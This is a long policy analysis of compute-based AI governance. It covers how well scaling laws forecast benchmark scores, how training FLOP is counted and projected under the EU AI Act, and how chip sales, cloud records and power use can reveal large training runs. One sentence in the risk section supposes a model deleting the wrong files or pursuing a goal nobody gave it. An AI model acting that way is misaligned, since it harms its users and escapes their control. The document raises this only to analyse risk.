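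The wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 5%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give those same answers 20% and 25%, and so get the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with compute, and scaling laws for loss don't provide that. The Brier score, one of the smoother measures recommended in 2023, didn't fix this problem.

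*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure makes its rise look gradual. For a regulator, the label matters less than whether anyone had the finer measure in time. Harm often depends on all-or-nothing success. For example, a program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't. Partial progress on a dangerous skill can give early warning that a FLOP count alone cannot, but only if somebody has picked the skill beforehand, written a test that gives partial credit and run it on a series of smaller models.

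### How well forecasts of test scores have worked

Developers have made some good forecasts under favourable conditions. Besides loss, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it fitted a power law to the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. This measure is much smoother than a count of problems solved. OpenAI registered the forecast before training ended, and the result was close for most groups of problems.

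OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of those groups because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. But a regulator would most like to know about the skills that small models lack completely. OpenAI also reported a test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the largest Llama 3 model's score on the ARC Challenge benchmark. Meta first used small training runs to predict how much probability the model would assign to correct answers. It then converted this prediction into a score, using a curve fitted partly to its older Llama 2 models. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was only slightly too low. This is impressive, but it concerns a single familiar test, and the forecast didn't depend on small runs alone.

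Task scores are less predictable outside these hand-picked cases. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that the score followed a simple curve as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

The text that researchers used to measure loss could also change which of two training datasets appeared better for a given task. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, behaved erratically in one research group's experiments and followed a clean curve in another's. Some of these failures may come from poor data. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure is therefore a fair description of one set of experiments,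 but it shouldn't be assumed to hold in general.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even if the model's size, architecture or way of splitting text into tokens changes. This is useful to a developer who keeps the same data, but not much help in comparing two companies, which train on different data and usually keep the details secret.

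Averages over many tests are easier to forecast than single tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that when David Owen related training compute to BIG-Bench scores in 2024, he could predict the aggregate but not the individual tasks. If 200 abilities each appear abruptly but at different amounts of compute, their average still rises smoothly. A forecaster can therefore predict the average well while knowing almost nothing about any one ability.

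Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar regularity across developers. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several other subjects. A single number for each model, close to a weighted average of its scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, this number rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

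S ≈ θ·log(C) + ν

Here S is the general capability score, C is training compute, and θ and ν are constants for each family. The equation fit each family very well (R² above 0.9), but the constants differed between families, so FLOP alone was a poor basis for comparing models from different developers.

Ruan and colleagues then tested whether general capability predicts particular skills. They fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, with a lower cutoff for arithmetic, and used the curves to predict the scores of 30 larger models. Four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the weaker models' results were enough to predict roughly where scores would rise. Predictions based on training FLOP instead of general capability had much larger errors. Earlier studies had often plotted only about five models over a huge range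 of compute, which can make a steep curve look like a sudden jump.

They also used the results of much weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many rounds of action. But the prediction also relied on GPT-4's own scores on ordinary tests, so it isn't a forecast from compute. It shows that someone who has run a few tests on a model can guess a good deal about what else it can do, which is useful right after training. The test group included only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other.

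Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best benchmark scores at a given time, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark result, with a typical error of 8 percentage points. Starting from training compute instead gave an error of about 10 or 11 points. Replacing the capability score with Elo ratings, which come from users choosing between two models' answers, gave errors of 9.5 points when starting from release date and almost 20 when starting from compute.

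Release date was a better predictor than compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because it captures both growth in compute and improvements in methods. There were few leading models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the ranking could easily change with more data. Still, these tests showed no clear advantage for compute over release date.

The same paper shows how much a score depends on the tools and instructions given to the model. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple setup. The best public system known to use that model solved 62.2%, with the same training compute. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts of the best score in January 2026, 54% with simple tools and 87% with well-developed ones. They warned that both might be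 too low because they ignored models that use more compute to answer.

### How far compute explains the differences between models

Explaining why existing models differ is a separate problem from forecasting a developer's next model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, developer and release period. They first corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

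Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model scoring 50% would be expected to reach about 69%, and one scoring 90% about 95%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Much of the rest came from differences between individual models that neither developer nor release period explained.

Among models from the same major developer, after adjusting for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as those at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. At the average slope, two such models with equal training compute might score 78% and 50%, a difference that a regulator ranking them by FLOP would miss.

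Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, based on a breakdown of the best models' scores. Between Llama 2 70B, the leader early in their data, and GPT-4.5, the leader at the end, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute alone would have added 2.9. Better shared methods added 0.7 and the developer's own advantages added 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

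Both results can be true. The best models differed by a factor of about 5,000 in compute, which outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency, but a tenfold difference in compute doesn't. A FLOP count is therefore good for distinguishing models trained with vastly different amounts of compute and much worse for ranking two models trained with similar amounts.

The frontier figure is less certain than it looks, though. The compute figures for the large closed models are outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues got similar overall results without those models, but leaving them out also removes GPT-4.5. The slope was also much flatter in a separate fit to the 61 largest models from major developers, where ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would account for roughly two thirds of the 2.5-point rise (about 1.7 points).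 The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because figures for the compute they use while doing so were not available to the researchers.

### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out most of what determines harm. When people deliberately use a model to hurt others, the expected number of successful attacks depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to attack, how often they get past its safeguards, how much the model helps them, and how often the target's defences fail. These factors multiply, so a change in any of them can outweigh a large change in capability.

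Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a million users and one in 100,000 wants to carry out a certain attack. Safeguards stop nine of these ten people. The one who gets through has a 20% chance of completing the plan with the model's help, and defences block half of completed plans. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1.

The developer now trains a model that doubles the attacker's chance to 40% but offers it to only a thousand users. Even if those users are no more trustworthy than the public, the expected number drops to 0.0002, so the more capable model carries a five-hundredth of the risk. If the developer instead publishes the parameters of the old model and attackers remove the safeguards, the expected number rises from 0.1 to 1 with no additional training compute, and it rises further if publication brings in new users.

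Part of that number would exist without AI. Policymakers need to know how much a model adds to what attackers could already do with a search engine, a textbook or an older model. A model can score very well on chemistry questions and add little, because the answers are in any library. It can add a lot if it finds the one mistake that was holding an attacker back.

Some attacks include steps outside the computer that limit their chance of success. If a plan requires a material that an attacker has only a 5% chance of obtaining, advice that doesn't help the attacker get it can't raise the chance of success above 5%, even if it is perfect on everything else. As in the p^k example, every step has to succeed, but here that protects society. A purely digital attack may have no such limit, so equal progress on tests of the two kinds of attack can mean very different changes in danger.

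Both defenders and attackers can use AI models. A system that finds flaws in banking software can help the bank's engineers fix them or help thieves exploit them, and which happens first depends on who has early access and how fast the bank can act. As training gets cheaper, a leading company's capabilities spread to others, including malicious users. Whether the delay before they do reduces the risk depends on how defenders use that time.

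A model can also cause harm when no user is malicious. It might delete the wrong files or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The risk of such harm depends on how its developer trained it and what its users let it control. A weaker model with access to a company's payment system could do more damage than a stronger one that can only write text.

An official who learns that a developer will use ten times as much compute, with broadly similar methods, can reasonably expect a model that does better on broad tests. Based on figures from Mertens and colleagues, its odds of answering an exam question correctly might be 1.6 to 2.2 times as high. This is enough to justify a closer look at the model.

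Scaling trends aren't enough to predict when AI will gain a specific dangerous skill. Pimpale and colleagues tried something similar with RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. Even with results from eight models on that benchmark, their best guess was that agents would match the experts in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. For a skill that nobody has yet written a test for, an official has no scores to extrapolate from.

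## How training compute is counted and projected

To find out whether a model is above a legal threshold, its developer has to estimate how many operations were used to train it. Two formulas are in common use, one based on the model and its training data and the other on the chips. The European Commission (2025) accepts either in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how it interprets the AI Act. Developers may use another method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

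### Counting from the model

The parameter-based count uses the approximation from Kaplan and colleagues:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

D is again the number of training tokens, but N counts only the active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing each token.

A dense model uses every parameter for each token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N, the number of active parameters, is much smaller than the total. If such a model had 400 billion parameters, used 40 billion for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model above the threshold.

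A token counts toward D each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, is a good case for trying out both methods. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the formula. With 405 billion parameters, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

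6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

(Their study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position. One of the four authors is Lennart Heim, of Heim and Koessler.)

The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, but this makes little difference here because Llama trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. Only about 5% of its training used passages of 131,000. A fuller calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. They recommend the simple formula unless a developer trains mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

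Another exception is training in which the developer freezes some parameters. A frozen parameter needs about 4 operations per token instead of 6, because the computer still passes information through it but doesn't calculate how to adjust it.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based count multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, or for one calculation to finish before the next can start. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

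Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, so the cluster could in theory perform 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. At 40% utilisation, it would need 68 days to reach the parameter-based figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

Now suppose an outsider knows only how many chips Meta used and what type they were. Large training runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so the outsider can try the typical values:

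| Length of run | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | 3.4 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The parameter-based count falls toward the lower end of this range. The highest figure is six times the lowest, so the estimate is imprecise, but all nine figures are above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The outsider could therefore classify the model correctly under the Act without knowing its size, its data or the exact length of the run.

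A developer can count its training compute much more accurately from its own logs, but it can still get the peak speed or the utilisation wrong. Peak speed depends on the number format. Chips typically handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit training run doubles the count. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. If the real utilisation was 30%, the total would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

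Developers often report "model FLOP utilisation", the number of tokens the system processes per second as a share of the number it could process at peak speed. To calculate that maximum, they use the number of operations per token, which is about 6N. Putting this figure into the hardware formula therefore just gives 6ND again, so the two counts agree by construction and can't be used to check each other. For an independent check, the utilisation figure has to come from records of what the chips were doing.

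Those records include some repeated work that doesn't improve the model. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Recomputing everything from the forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, so the chips do a third more work for the same model. The Commission doesn't require developers to count recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body of leading AI developers, excludes it from the count.

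### How far the two counts disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897. The high R² shows that the estimates are closely related, but it doesn't measure how well they agree, since it would be 1 even if one method always gave exactly twice the other's estimate. The sample is also small and leaves out the more secretive developers.

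An error of a factor of 1.4 is small next to the tenfold gap between the AI Act's threshold and the one in the revoked US order. It can move a model across the AI Act's 10^25 threshold only if the model's true compute is between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^26, about 15% of them would be in that range.

A 1.4-fold difference in compute also has little effect on what a model can do. At the average slope that Mertens and colleagues found, it would raise a score of 50% on their exam to about 53%. Models from the same developer can differ 41-fold in efficiency, so more accurate counting would barely improve compute as a guide to capability.

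Near the threshold, though, the choice of method can decide whether a company has extra legal duties, and the company has a reason to prefer the lower number. The Commission's 30% margin limits this somewhat. With the error measured as a percentage of each estimate, two estimates of the same run can both be within 30% of the true value only if they differ by a factor of less than about 1.9. An average disagreement of a factor of 1.4 fits within that limit, but if the two methods differ by a factor of 2, at least one of them is outside the margin.

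### Deciding what to include

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which operations count towards a model's training compute. This mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, says that pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, and that developers now rely much more on methods that the rules often fail to count. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that fine-tuning on example answers took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, they cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total.

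They propose three rules:

- **Default inclusion.** A developer counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the final model. In doubtful cases it asks whether the computation updates those parameters, or creates training inputs that depend on the current state of the model. If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts.
- **Dual estimates.** The developer reports both a parameter-based and a hardware-based figure, and the regulator uses their mean.
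- **A 20% significance cut-off.** The developer doesn't have to track minor operations in detail if together they take less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them.

The study is inconsistent in how it combines two estimates. The main text takes their geometric mean, while an annex takes their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower estimate. The two means are within 2% of each other when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but when they differ by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times.

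Erben and colleagues based the 20% cut-off on measurement error. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one, which they rounded up to 20%. But measurement error can raise or lower a count, while leaving out compute always lowers it. A run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP with 20% left out would be counted as exactly 10^25. DeepSeek-R1's post-training, which greatly improved its reasoning, would be right at the cut-off.

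**Self-play.** DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, and the result became a training example for its neural network. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move took 10^11. A developer who counted only the training would miss 99.8% of the compute. The search counts under the default-inclusion rule because the examples depended on how well the network was playing at the time. AlphaGo Zero only plays Go, so it isn't a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but language models can also learn from their own attempts.

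**Preference tuning.** This teaches a language model to give the kind of answer people prefer. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, several models first answered a set of prompts and another model graded the answers. The developers paired better answers with worse ones. They then trained the model to make the better answers more probable relative to a frozen earlier version of itself. Erben and colleagues count that last stage, including the frozen model's calculations:

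(6 + 2) × (1.5 × 10^8 tokens) × (4.05 × 10^11 parameters) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model, and it raised an average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Under the 20% cut-off, the developer doesn't have to track it. Erben and colleagues warn that methods that use this little compute can still improve the specific skills a regulator worries about.

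The case also shows that the default inclusion rule needs some interpretation. Some of the answers came from the model the developers were about to tune. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute that generated them because other developers could reuse the answers. Yet those answers depended on the state of the model, much as AlphaGo Zero's games did. The difference seems to be how useful the material would be to other developers, which is a matter of degree.

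Counting only active parameters works well for a mixture-of-experts model that is trained as a whole. But a developer can also build one by combining finished models, say ten that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, for a total of 10^25, because they think the combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. They admit that a company could hide compute this way. The Commission says to include the compute that trained all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum also adds everything up if the developer trains the parts further as one model. The choice of definition changes the total tenfold in this example, far more than any measurement error would.

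All three leave out discarded experiments. The Commission excludes them because they improve the final model only through what people learn from them. This ties the count to one model, but a company can use a lot of compute to find a better training method and report only the compute for the run that used it.

### Synthetic data and the text of the Act

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it from the training compute count, provided that others could reuse the data. They point out that nobody counts the effort of writing human text, and that an auditor often can't tell whether a model generated a dataset, or which model did. They also don't want to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it.

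This exclusion is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, which lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data should therefore count, but still exclude it in their recommended method. They had advised on the Commission's guidelines, which include it.

Under the guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Read literally, this exemption would let a company lower its count by publishing the synthetic data it generates.

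Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can more than double a model's total. Suppose training alone uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the training tokens come from a model of the same size, and the developer kept one generated sample in ten. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so each token kept takes about 20, compared with 6 for training on it once. Generation therefore adds about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total just above the 10^25 threshold. The developer would have systemic-risk duties under the Commission's count, while the count that Erben and colleagues recommend would put the model at only half the threshold.

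The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public synthetic data | Excluded if reusable | Included, with rejected samples | Not addressed |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded if reusable | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Discarded experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Finished models combined into a mixture of experts | Largest one only | All | All, if trained further together |
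| Number formats | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | All operations count equally |
| Tolerance | Minor operations under 20% need no detailed tracking | Estimate accurate to within 30% | Approximations may change the total by less than 5% |

The agreement on number formats weakens for some experimental models that store each parameter in about one bit, which replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula for these models could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They got 0.16 by dividing 6 by the energy saving, so it reflects energy use rather than the number of operations and contradicts their own advice to treat all operations alike.

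### Projecting the next run

A developer who uses the hardware-based count before training starts has to estimate utilisation, usually from smaller trial runs. Breakdowns have little effect on utilisation. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

Outsiders mostly project training compute by extending the trend of four- to fivefold growth a year, which also appears in the Epoch data for 2018 to 2024 that Erben and colleagues cite. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips, faster chips and longer runs, which are three of the four terms in the hardware formula. Each contributed about equally over the whole period, but recently the growing number of chips has contributed the most.

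Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in training compute, but they can't do so indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It considers runs of more than a year unlikely, and on current trends the largest would reach that length around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. If run length then stopped growing and other trends continued, total compute growth would fall from between 4 and 5 times a year to between 2.9 and 3.6, and a tenfold increase would take 22 to 26 months instead of 17 to 20. Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster, but their spending would have to grow faster too. Operations have been getting cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so fourfold to fivefold annual growth in compute already requires spending on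 training to roughly triple or quadruple each year.

If training compute keeps growing at its historical rate of four to five times a year, projecting from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 gives roughly 6 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. That is close to the 10^27 that David Sacks gave for leading models, although Llama is only one possible starting point. The uncertainty grows quickly with time, so after five years fivefold annual growth gives three times as much compute as fourfold growth.

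Forecasters can also project training compute from new data centres, because companies build them before they train the models. In July 2024 xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100 GPUs. At 40% utilisation it could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But a company may use only part of a cluster for one run, or use several clusters together, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

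Checking any of these projections against actual models is getting harder. Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report training compute. Developers appear to have disclosed no figures for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that its database often relies on estimates of compute because papers and other sources don't report it clearly.

Such estimates can be wide, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Using the typical run lengths and utilisation from the Llama table, its training compute comes to between 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the AI Act's threshold. If a model's chip count hasn't leaked, an outsider may have to estimate its compute from the growth trend, and that estimate can't be used to test whether the trend has continued.

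## How large-scale compute is detected, reported and metered

Outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute because they see little of the training process, but the companies involved see much more. The chip seller knows who bought the hardware, the electricity company knows how much power the building draws, the cloud company knows which customer used which chips and for how long, and the developer knows what the chips were used for. Overseeing AI through compute mostly means getting these companies to report what they know and finding ways to check it.

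### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large-scale compute is easier to detect than a dataset or an algorithm, which can sit on a laptop anywhere. A leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, along with a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity to run them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 100,000 in xAI's Memphis cluster would draw up to 70 megawatts before counting any other equipment. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres from outside, using satellite images and public documents such as building permits. Trade figures also help. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the US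 tightened controls on exports to China. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of US export controls.) These methods don't help much at a small scale, because a few dozen chips in an ordinary server room don't stand out.

Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to provide chips. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, even if the company operates elsewhere. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop them. A government that wants to deny somebody compute therefore has to control renting as well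 as buying.

Data and algorithms have no useful unit of quantity. A terabyte of text might be worthless or the best training data in the world. Chips have known peak speeds, and cloud companies charge for them by the hour. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which have half as many bits, so the TPP stays the same.

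*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify those figures.

A handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A rule aimed at a few companies can therefore reach almost every advanced chip. The November rule uses this advantage by presuming that certain advanced chips leaving a factory are meant for data centres, and it makes that presumption harder to overturn when the designer comes from certain countries. The advantage may not last, as Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give buyers a reason to build their own supply chains.

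### What people can see at each stage

The path from a chip to a finished model has six points where somebody can observe it.

| Stage | Who sees it | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Seller, exporter, export-control agency | Type and number of chips, buyer, destination | What the buyer will do with them |
| Data-centre construction | Builder, electricity supplier, local officials, satellite observers | Location and rough capacity | Who will use the chips |
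| Cloud contract | Cloud company | Customer, chips rented, length of rental | Often the customer's own customers |
| Planned run | Developer | Expected training compute | How capable the model will be |
| Run in progress | Developer, cloud company if there is one | Chip-hours, power use, network traffic | How the developer will use the model |
| Finished model | Developer, then testers and users | Capability | Training compute, unless the developer discloses it |

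Governments can first get exact figures when chips are sold. Under the November rule, exporters who send advanced chips to US-owned companies in five countries can avoid the new licence requirement if they report to BIS every month. The reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). Officials can add up these figures to find out how much capacity a company is acquiring, perhaps months before it trains anything.

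The US can also attach conditions to a sale, as it did in January 2026 for certain chips sold to China (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the US. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount that US customers receive, and the recipient must screen remote users. This screening depends on the recipient's own checks, so it is much harder to verify from the US than the number of chips in a shipment.

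A completed data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of its capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, and the chips in the Memphis cluster alone could draw more than 450 times as much. Infrared images can also reveal heat from an undeclared data centre. But climate simulations and financial models use a lot of power too, and according to the paper, no known published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake them for AI training. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, which together are more informative than either alone.

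Cloud companies have the best records of compute use. They already record chip types and hours for billing, as well as how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If a company set its warning at half that total, a customer using 16,384 H100s would trigger it after about nine days.

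A cloud company's records show which account used the chips, but not necessarily who was behind it. Proposed "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, would therefore have the company verify a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. A single company can do this fairly easily, but it cannot see what the customer rents from its competitors, and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to check it.

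### Advance notice of a training run

Only the developer knows about a training run before it starts, so a government has to ask the developer for that information. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so Erben and colleagues think developers can tell one to three weeks before pre-training whether a model will cross the threshold.

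If the developer knows three weeks before the run starts and takes the full two weeks to notify, the Commission gets a week's notice. If the developer knows only one week before, the notification arrives a week into the run. A cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B performs about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a week at 40% utilisation, so the Commission would still learn of the model before it crossed the threshold, with about nine tenths of a Llama-sized run left.

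That is enough time to ask how the developer plans to test the model, but little time to stop anything. The developer only has to give notice and doesn't need permission to carry on. The deadline also depends on what the developer knew and when, which an official can establish only from internal plans. An official can much more easily check whether the developer gave any notice before it released the model.

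### Checking what a developer declares

A cloud company could in principle detect a customer's training run while it is under way, without inspecting the job's contents. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and their power use, memory traffic and communication follow a fairly regular pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers (programs that sort workloads into types) that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

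Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alerts when few jobs are AI training. Suppose 500 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of training jobs and 95% of other jobs. It would flag 475 training jobs and wrongly flag 475 others, so half of its alerts would be false. The company could reduce the number of false alerts by looking only at very large jobs. A bigger uncertainty is how well these classifiers work when customers try to disguise their jobs, which nobody has systematically tested.

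A regulator can also compare the compute a developer declares for a training run, which may be calculated from the size of the model and its data, with an estimate based on the cloud company's chip-hours. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, so an unexplained tenfold gap would be very hard to attribute to measurement error. If the developer owns the data centre, the regulator can use chip purchases and electricity bills instead. These give an upper limit on the site's total compute, but not how much of it went into one model.

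After release, the model's performance provides another check on the declared compute, though a weak one. If a developer declared a tenth of the compute it really used, its model would perform surprisingly well for the declared figure. But Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency can differ by more than tenfold, even between models from the same developer. A surprisingly good model is therefore a reason to ask for the training logs, but the developer may have reported its compute accurately and trained the model efficiently.

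*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these methods on a four-point scale of technical readiness:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Recognising training from power use and chip activity | Deployable now if the customer cooperates; near-term if not |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term |
| Monitoring a site's power use | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
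| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |

"Near-term" means needing more engineering but no new science. The methods governments could use now all rely on companies cooperating, which is reasonable for domestic law but much less so for a treaty between rivals.

### Meters and location checks on the chip

A meter built into a chip would count its operations anywhere, including in a private data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs.

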